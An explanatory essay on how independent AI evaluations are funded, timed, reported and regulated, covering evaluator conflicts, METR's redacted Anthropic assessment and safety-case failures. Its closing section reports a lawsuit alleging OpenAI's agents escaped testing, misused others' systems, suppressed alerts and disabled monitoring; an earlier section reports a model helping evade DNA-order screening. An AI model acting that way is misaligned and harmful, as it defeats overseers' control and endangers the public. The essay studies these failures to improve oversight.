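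*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives a similar example from the energy company Enron. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from consulting for the company and, according to the paper, ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. The comparison is a reason to look closely at Accenture's two roles, but it is not evidence that Accenture's evaluators have overlooked anything.

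Personal ties are harder to avoid. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that a lead outside investigator of the attack on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation had ended. This rules out the conflict of having a spouse on the board during the investigation, but the reply doesn't cover when discussions about the appointment began.

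Auditors can also form ties with a company's staff while working there. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, says that embedded auditors get a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and come to see the staff almost as friends. But he also says that auditors primarily need access to people, because a million documents are no more useful to them than none. If he is right on both points, evaluators need to interview staff often without growing too close to them. Rotating the evaluators would be one way to do this.

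### Four days with GPT-6 Astra

SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. OpenAI agreed to give it five business days. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then received only four days. According to AEF-1, the standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. NPR reported these figures from SecureBio's own disclosure. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which also studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice.

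Suppose a reviewer reads 100 transcripts a day, and one transcript in 1,000 shows a serious fault. The reviewer has about a 33% chance of seeing at least one such transcript in four days, and about an 86% chance in 20 days. A reviewer who finds nothing in four days has learned much less than one who finds nothing in 20, but "independent testing found no serious problems" would be true in both cases.

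SecureBio had longer to test the next flagship model. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access on 26 October and sent OpenAI its first findings on 30 October. In one test, SecureBio asked the model to help get around the screening that companies use to catch dangerous DNA orders. With OpenAI's separate biology filters turned off, the model refused only 2.1% of these requests, although earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version, which refused every request even without the filters. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later.

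Versions with all the normal safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so ordinary users would probably not have noticed the fault. It mattered because someone might trick the filters or have permission to use the model without them. SecureBio found it within a week, which shows that a short review can be useful. But fixing the fault and testing the new version also took time. If SecureBio had first seen the model four days before the launch, OpenAI would have had to choose between delaying the release and leaving the second layer of protection weak.

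### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1 is a standard in which evaluators try to set terms that they can ask every company to meet. The AI Evaluator Forum published it in December 2025. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded this network and now chairs it. The standard includes a checklist that evaluators fill in about their access, methods and conflicts of interest. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, explains under five headings how it meets the conditions.

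| Condition | How SecureBio applies it |
|---|---|
| Sufficient access and resources | Asks for models close to the release version, and for versions without safety filters; reports which ones it received and whether the access was good enough |
| Few conflicts of interest | Sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, but never accepts funding that depends on the results; discloses funding and other conflicts |
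| Freedom of analysis | Chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports |
| Open methods and results | Publishes the tests, settings, results and dates of access |
| Protection of sensitive information | Removes dangerous or confidential details, but not unfavourable findings; says whether the removals affect its conclusions |

These conditions address several faults in earlier safety results. An evaluator who reports the exact version and settings gives readers most of a result's provenance. SecureBio also goes beyond the standard by keeping some test items entirely private, so it can notice when a model does suspiciously well on the items others have seen. But writing down a condition doesn't give the evaluator the power to enforce it. When SecureBio had four days instead of 20, it could record the difference but couldn't make OpenAI wait.

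In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Joe Bak-Coleman questions whether the Forum's twelve members are independent. He points out that people move freely between AI companies, evaluators and the charities that fund them. Many of those charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the research on AI risk. Some of the movement's wealthy donors have also invested in AI companies. He asks how readers would feel about an oil company's inspectors if oil investors funded them through a charity.

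Bak-Coleman applies METR's test for conflicts of interest, which is whether full disclosure would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust in the assessment". METR wrote the test for staff on a particular assessment, and he extends it to the whole field's funding and staffing. That is a fair question, but his map of connections doesn't show that any finding was biased. It is also unclear which results these donors would favour. A donor with shares in an AI company may want reassuring results, while one who gives because they fear AI may expect alarming ones.

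### Checking the criticisms against the standard

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the wording of AEF-1. Bak-Coleman's best criticism concerns the checklist question of whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". An evaluator who left the company last month, or hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

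He cites METR's assessment of Anthropic before its share sale. One evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR correctly answered no to the question about simultaneous employment. In another of his examples, someone left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a report that covered OpenAI. The checklist for that report didn't mention the earlier job.

The standard also has a general condition that evaluators clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, and a pending job offer surely counts as one. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for the job talks, so METR seems to have published them even though the specific question didn't require it. The gap is more in the checklist than in the standard, but it still matters because a busy evaluator is likely to answer only the questions on the form. Adding "or in the past four years, or in current job talks"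 to the question would close most of the gap.

His second criticism is that AEF-1 bars a company from controlling its evaluator but doesn't bar the company's competitors from doing so. The wording he quotes supports this, though he notes that evaluators must disclose any shares a competitor holds in them. His example is Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, in which Anthropic invested in 2025. It isn't clear from public announcements whether Anthropic still has those shares or any control over Goodfire.

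A competitor's influence, if it had any effect, would probably make an evaluator too harsh on OpenAI, so it is not an obvious source of false reassurance. The AI Evaluator Forum has since set stricter terms for embedded work in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter in which more than 100 people called for evaluators that no frontier AI company owns or governs. That would also rule out control by a competitor. They also opposed "other significant commercial business" between evaluators and these companies. Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic seems hard to reconcile with that condition, depending on what counts as significant.

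Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and can't deal with the hope of future access. The last problem is probably the hardest to fix with a better form. METR already discloses that it has a reason to stay on good terms with companies, but disclosing that reason doesn't remove it.

Evaluators and companies reply that the field is small and needs people who understand these systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, said that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers.

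This is a good reason not to ban everyone who has worked at an AI company, but it doesn't justify leaving recent employers off a checklist. Bak-Coleman describes a compromise from American heart medicine, where experts with relevant company ties can discuss a guideline but can't vote on the recommendations affected. An evaluation team could similarly let a former OpenAI engineer explain the training system but leave the verdict to others. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, adds that academics and government agencies can do evaluations too.

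### A common fund and random assignment

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the 2025 levels they cite. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and evaluators would move to a different company after a set period.

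The Gujarat experiment supports central payment when it is combined with random assignment, back-checks and pay for accuracy. Koivula and Tlaie include central payment and selection, but not those other three changes. A fund that hired the same popular evaluator for every company would still stop companies from choosing a lenient one. But if the companies had seats on the fund's board, they could choose a lenient evaluator together, since none would welcome a finding that delayed every launch.

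Random assignment would be harder with a few dozen organisations than with pollution auditors, because a biology laboratory can't do the work of a computer security expert. The fund could draw at random from the qualified groups in each specialism, but a small field might have only two or three. A company could then guess which evaluators it would meet again and try to stay on good terms with all of them.

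Back-checks might transfer better. The fund could ask a second group to rerun a random tenth of each evaluator's tests on the same model, without saying in advance which tenth. This would work well for a refusal rate, which two groups can measure and compare, but less well for a judgement that the risk of catastrophe is very low, because nobody can measure that risk independently. If evaluators earned more for accuracy, they might also concentrate on questions whose answers somebody could check.

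A fund would also have no control over access unless the companies gave it some. In Gujarat, an auditor assigned to a plant could measure its chimney emissions, but an AI company decides which checkpoints, records and employees an evaluator sees, as OpenAI does with its embedded assessors. Companies would therefore need to agree to a minimum level of access and time before they knew which evaluator was coming. Neither the Gujarat experiment nor the laboratory studies tested what happens when the company under inspection controls access to the evidence.

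Rotation has weaker support than central payment. Koivula and Tlaie take it from the rules for auditing listed companies in Britain and from vehicle inspections, so they are arguing by analogy. Rotation should reduce the friendships that worried Chiodo. But a new team has to learn how the company trains and monitors its models, and it may learn very little of this in four days.

### Penalties for careless review

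Penalties could make checking worthwhile for an evaluator who would otherwise skip it. In the invented company where 900 of 1,000 models are safe, about 21% of unchecked passes come from broken reports, and a check costs $10,000. Suppose an evaluator can skip the check and still collect the fee, but a regulator re-examines one pass in ten and fines the evaluator if the report is broken. Each unchecked pass then carries about a 2% chance of a fine, so the fine has to exceed about $487,000 before checking is cheaper on average than skipping the check.

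Few small non-profits could survive a fine of that size, and an evaluator that feared one might refuse to give any verdict. The regulator could instead fine evaluators for skipping the check, whether or not the report is broken. If the evaluator's records always reveal a skipped check, the chance of a fine for skipping rises to 10%, and a fine just over $100,000 is enough to deter it. This is also fairer, because whether an evaluator's verdict is right depends partly on luck, even when the evaluator is careful. Clifford likewise held his shipowner guilty whether or not the ship sank.

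The accuracy payments in Gujarat are experimental evidence that consequences for auditors can help, though they were tested as part of a package of reforms. There is no such evidence for fines or lawsuits against AI evaluators. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's results are also a reason for doubt, because their participants' private judgements stayed biased even though the bias cost them money. A penalty can make evaluators open the log, but it may not stop them from interpreting it in their client's favour.

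### Laws and voluntary pledges

Kokotajlo told NPR that only legal mandates for outside evaluations, including rules about how extensive they should be, would change the balance of power. Around the end of September 2026, NPR reported that no such laws existed and that the European Union's AI Act recommended outside evaluators for large developers but did not require them. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* records that the EU's AI Office has held a workshop on how qualified and independent these evaluators should be.

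Requiring audits is not enough to make them reliable. Gujarat's plants had been required to hire auditors for more than a decade when the economists arrived, and the auditors were still reporting most violators as compliant. A law that required AI companies to hire an evaluator, but let them choose the evaluator, the fee and the deadline, would recreate the system that failed there. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

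Whether auditors have reason to check carefully depends on how the audit scheme is designed, as two California bills from 2025 show. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. That protection would give developers a strong reason to seek a review. But if they can choose among several bodies, each body has a reason to be the easiest to satisfy, unless the state checks the bodies' work and withdraws approval from lenient ones. AB 1405 would have set up a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would make it easier to hold careless auditors to account, but their clients would still pay them.

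In the United States, the main national commitment is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. CNBC noted that the wider plans for outside evaluation did not settle who would fund the evaluators, what access they would have or whom they would report to.

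A public promise makes it more embarrassing for a company to have no auditor. Henry Papadatos, who directs the non-profit SaferAI, told Curi earlier that month that companies' voluntary transparency was good but rested only on their goodwill. The accord also rests only on goodwill, and a company could satisfy it with an evaluator who has four days, depends on the company for future access and never asks which checkpoint the 98% came from.

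## How reports and safety cases record or obscure the origin of evidence

Most people who want to know where the 98% came from will have only a document to rely on, such as a system card or a safety case. Its authors decide which facts about the test to record, and they often start from the conclusion they are supposed to support. One of the best-documented examples of such failures comes from military aviation.

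### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe.

The Ministry of Defence already had a safety case for the Nimrod, which the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had compiled in the few years before the accident. Haddon-Cave thought that careful work on it would have revealed the danger and saved the aircraft. But the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. He found that BAE left roughly 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, yet gave its customer the impression that it had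 finished the job. QinetiQ, the project's independent adviser, approved the work without reading BAE's reports.

The safety case cited in-service experience to rate a fuel leak near the hot pipe as improbable, although the fleet was recording dozens of fuel leaks a year. Tracing that single entry to its source would have raised doubts.

Thirty years of flying is evidence, as were the many voyages of Clifford's old ship. But the RAF hurriedly added mid-air refuelling in 1982 for the Falklands War, and much of the earlier record came from flying the aircraft without it. Relying on that record was much the same mistake as applying an old checkpoint's score to a newer model.

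Nobody checked the evidence for the Nimrod closely, because everyone involved thought they already knew the aircraft was safe. The review doesn't show that they all wanted it to pass. It had flown for decades, which gave them an honest reason to expect that it was sound, and Haddon-Cave also blamed cost-cutting and reorganisation at the ministry.

### Whether safety cases invite confirmation bias

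The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage bias, because people whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it is not. She recommended that engineers instead look for ways the system could cause harm.

Little and Nunnari's second experiment gives her some support, since having to argue a side affected people more when they knew their side before reading the evidence. But a team told to prove that a system is dangerous would presumably be biased too. It might hold back a safe system, or raise so many weak objections that managers stop listening. When a missed hazard can kill people, a bias towards finding danger is usually less harmful than a bias towards finding safety.

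Defenders of safety cases, such as Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at the University of York, place more of the blame on how organisations write and review them. A company without a safety case will still decide that its system is safe, but outsiders will find it harder to see why. The Nimrod safety case supports both sides, because it helped to reassure people before the accident but also let Haddon-Cave work out afterwards exactly where the reasoning had failed.

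Robin Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby accept that confirmation bias is a danger and try to guard against it in their method, Assurance 2.0. Authors must look for *defeaters*, reasons why the argument could fail, and record how they dealt with each one. For the 98% slide, one defeater is "the tested checkpoint is not the one up for release". The authors could refute it with a log from the test, narrow the claim to the older checkpoint, or openly acknowledge the doubt and explain why it is small enough to accept. They keep the defeater in the document even after refuting it, because a later reviewer may well have the same worry.

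Bloomfield and Rushby also ask authors to consider how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. When the invented company's test is sound, a safe model is 4.5 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one (90% against 20%). Unchecked broken reports lower the ratio to about 2.7 (78% against 29%). An author who must write down the probability that an unsafe model passes at least has to think about how that could happen.

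Authors who want the case to succeed can still list only the defeaters they know how to refute. They may also accept a weak refutation, just as BAE's customer accepted a weak hazard log. Someone else should therefore write at least some of the defeaters, preferably a person with no part in the release. Researchers could test how much defeaters help by giving several teams the same system with hidden faults. Some teams would write an ordinary safety case and others one with defeaters, and the researchers would count the faults each team found.

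### What AI developers' reports leave unexplained

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, examined how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported tests of dangerous capabilities. His main complaint was that the companies published results and declared the risk acceptable without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on several biology tests. OpenAI still concluded that the model was only close to being able to give novices meaningful help with a biological weapon, and did not say what score would have changed this conclusion. Stein-Perlman also thought the companies did too little to bring out their models' full abilities, and published too little for outsiders to tell how much this mattered.

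The complaint is about validity, since nobody suggested the scores were fake. It doesn't show that the models were dangerous. A company may have good reasons that it didn't write down, but readers can't assess them.

By 2026 the reports were longer, but some of the same gaps remained. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview included a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated how much more productive the model made them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what question the staff had answered and how long they had spent on it, which are basic facts about where the estimate came from. Someone who spends an hour considering how long last month's work would have taken without the model gives much better evidence than someone who quickly types "4x". Redwood suggested that if Anthropic did not find the survey very meaningful, it should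 say so or leave it out.

Anthropic was more open about another gap. After interviewing the people involved, it attributed the identifiable gains behind Mythos Preview to human research, not to help from AI. It called this its most direct evidence on the question, but also the evidence it was least able to substantiate publicly. Readers therefore know that the claim rests on interviews and that they can't check it.

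Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also used a staff survey as evidence. Anthropic invited METR to review the section on AI that automates AI research, and METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. It found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Stein-Perlman's criticism therefore still applied to at least one important argument in 2026.

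### Audit cards, STREAM and a completed record

*Audit Cards*, a 2025 paper by Leon Staufer and colleagues, found that most evaluation reports left out important context, such as the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had. It proposed attaching a short card to each report that covers six subjects: who the auditors are, what they examined, their methods, their access and resources, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who can review or challenge the result.

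*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, covers the test itself in more detail. Developers should report why the test is relevant to a real threat, how the testers built and scored it, how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities, and how the model and people performed on the same tasks. Developers should then explain how the results led to their conclusion. They should state which results would have overturned it, whether they decided this in advance, how long staff had to interpret the results, and whether any staff disagreed. These last requests should help most against motivated acceptance, because they cover the conditions under which people are likely to accept a favourable result too readily. AEF-1 asks for some of the same facts, but mainly from outside evaluators.

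Here is what a short record for the 98% result might look like, with invented entries.

| Subject | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chat product refuses most direct requests for dangerous help |
| Model | Checkpoint from 3 March; the release version had three more weeks of training to make it more helpful |
| Safeguards | Filter on; it blocked 310 of the 500 requests before they reached the model |
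| Requests | 500 written by the safety team, of which 120 also appeared in training |
| Runs | Six, with different standing instructions: 98%, 91%, 90%, 90%, 90% and 89%; the slide shows the highest |
| Scoring | Automatic; a person read 50 of the 490 apparent refusals and found that two had in fact given help |
| People and time | Developer's own staff; two days to interpret the results; one tester objected to the choice of run |

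Some of these entries matter much more than others. If the model refused all 120 requests it had seen in training, it still refused 370 of the other 380, or 97.4%. Leaving out the entry about the overlap with training would hardly have misled anyone here, although readers couldn't know that without seeing it.

The filter matters to anyone who will use the model without it. The model itself received 190 requests and refused 180 (94.7%), so it helped more than twice as often as the slide suggests. The choice of run makes a larger difference, since the six runs average 91.3%, a failure rate of 8.7% instead of 2%.

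The scoring entry reveals uncertainty that the slide left out. If two in every 50 apparent refusals actually gave help, about 20 of the 490 would be mistakes, and the true refusal rate would be about 94%. But a sample of 50 is small, so the number of mistakes could plausibly be anywhere from a few to more than 60. Reading another 200 answers would narrow that range considerably.

The checkpoint would be the most serious detail to omit. Readers can correct for the other problems at least roughly, but they can't calculate from the March results what three more weeks of training did, so the company has to test the release version. The record took perhaps an hour to write, and a manager who read it would have trouble presenting the 98% without a warning.

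A signed log of every run would make the entry "six" easier to trust.

### METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic

A company may know where its evidence came from and still decide not to publish it. METR encountered this in the autumn of 2026, when it investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI systems greatly accelerate their own development, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared safeguards.

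In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic kept the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before, because models had reached the top of the scale on its best task-based tests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that AI assistance was significantly speeding up the company's research, though Anthropic did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast.

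METR published two documents on 5 November. One was a review, included in METR's list of updates, of the August report's section on automated research. METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration, and KSL explained that METR based this judgement partly on a private version of the report and other non-public data. The other document was METR's own assessment, based on work at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October.

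For that assessment, Anthropic provided METR with test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and the efficiency of its training methods, internal surveys and forecasts, and about 15 interviews with important staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that the interviews followed an agreed scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics, and that in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information it considered too sensitive.

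METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The clearest public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and thought that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration.

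Anthropic's August statement was about the speed of its research, while METR's figure describes growth in what the models can do, two months later. These figures alone therefore don't prove that the August report was wrong. The charge of understatement depends largely on documents that outsiders haven't seen.

The choice of models also changes the number. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7. METR explained that its own figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Both numbers can be correct, but a reader who doesn't know which models went into each might think one was a mistake.

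METR was as sceptical of alarming numbers as of reassuring ones. In informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, staff using the company's most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

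#### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and the findings did depend on the removed material.

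uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of METR's report, includes METR's account of the consequences. Much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. METR acknowledged that readers could not judge this evidence for themselves, and would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal for questions this important.

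Besides protecting commercial secrets, Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. McCandlish argued in a post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that such help would worsen the risks that worry METR. He called the redactions a trade-off and thought Anthropic had made the right call, but said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

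Commercial sensitivity is a plausible reason, since a detailed account of what makes AI research faster would interest competitors. It is also a convenient one, because a company about to sell shares can call a great deal commercially sensitive. But Anthropic let METR publish a conclusion that criticised the company's risk report, so it wasn't simply suppressing bad news.

Readers who already fear rapid progress can make this mistake too. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that it published only the arguments it was allowed to make, and that its full case is stronger. He may be right, but METR described the undisclosed evidence as open to several interpretations. Readers who fill the gaps with the evidence they expect are accepting that evidence without knowing where it came from.

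#### What a reader can still check

Anyone can compare METR's review with the August report and see what Anthropic claimed at the time. The review also has a table showing which important evidence METR could discuss and which it could not, so readers can distinguish conclusions with visible support from those that require trusting METR.

Other organisations can re-measure the public scores of released models. But Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at those models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The sustained acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included, so outsiders can't test the most important data points.

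According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October. If it releases them under names that outsiders can match to METR's codenames, other evaluators can measure them and see whether the points on METR's chart were about right. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. This will usefully explain the company's view in more detail, but it will draw on the same private records, so it can't be independent confirmation.

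### Deciding the rules before seeing the result

A full record can show that somebody chose the best of six runs, but only after the choice has been made. Scientists have two ways to prevent such choices, and both involve setting the rules before they know the result.

In a *blind analysis*, researchers hide the answer from themselves until they have decided how to calculate it. Physicists at Fermilab did this when they measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. The clock that timed their signals ran at a secretly altered rate, which shifted the answer by an unknown amount. Two people outside the team kept the true rate in sealed envelopes. The physicists could look for faults in their equipment and argue about corrections, but they couldn't tell whether a correction moved the result towards the value they hoped for. They opened the envelopes in February 2021,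 after they had agreed on the analysis.

A safety team could similarly hide its refusal rate from itself by deciding which answers to exclude, and whether the scorer works, before anyone calculates the total. This is harder than in physics because a single transcript can show whether the model helped with a dangerous request. The team could mix transcripts from several models and remove the models' names, so that whoever checks the scorer doesn't know which errors would favour the new model. Someone outside the team should still see the results as they come in, in case the model does something that requires stopping the test.

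*Advance registration* means publishing a plan before the study begins, including the main outcome that will count as success. Without a plan, a team can measure several things and emphasise whichever turns out well. Suppose a company has four measures of safety, and an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing each one independently. The model then has a 59% chance of passing at least one. If the company had to name its main measure in advance, the model's chance of passing that measure would be 20%.

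Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015) examined 55 large trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered the main outcome in advance in the later trials but not in the earlier ones.

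The comparison can't prove that registration caused this large drop, because nobody assigned trials to register at random and registration began for all of them at the same time. Ordinary heart treatment had improved over these decades, which left less room for a new drug to help, and researchers may already have tested the most promising ideas. Kaplan and Irvin found that neither industry funding nor the use of placebos explained the change, but they could not rule out every other cause.

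Another of their findings makes the explanation more believable. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have been reported as successes, which is close to the earlier rate.

An AI company's registered plan would name the checkpoint, the test, the number of runs and the score needed to pass. The plan shows which result the company had agreed to count, and a log of every run complements it by showing what the company did. A team sometimes has a good reason to depart from its plan, such as a broken scorer. It should then publish both the planned result and the new one, and explain the change.

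### Legal duties to keep records and avoid false statements

Laws are beginning to require some of this disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also say how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing the material itself. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator could later see what was removed.

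SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A manager who sincerely believed a false claim about the 98% would therefore still have to show that it was reasonable to believe it without asking about the checkpoint.

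New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to record specific tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and to keep those records while a model was in use and for five years afterwards. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's law and, like that law, it prohibits false or misleading safety statements.

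The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to keep safety documentation for at least ten years and to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. The report should include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random samples are much better than examples the company picked, but five is very few. If 4% of apparent refusals actually gave help, as in the invented record, a random sample of five would have only about an 18% chance of including one. Under the AI Act itself, the European Commission can fine companies that give it incorrect or misleading information.

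#### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office as saying OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The state alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of misleading consumers about its efforts to test models safely, and relies on the state's consumer protection law and public nuisance law.

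The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that, according to the attorney general's office, OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight. The office alleges that OpenAI meanwhile "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. It counts at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* adds that the complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure, in early October, that internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If so, an absence of alerts was weak evidence that an agent had behaved well.

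OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since the attack, and to its stronger safeguards. Those reports help explain what happened, but they don't show whether the company had good grounds for its assurances when it gave them. No court has tested the state's allegations.

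The company's records could matter a great deal to the outcome. The complaint says that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with a small amount of public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Complete logs would help show which warnings staff received and when, and so whether they ignored the signs or missed them. California may not need to prove which, because under its consumer law a statement can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, whatever the speaker believed.
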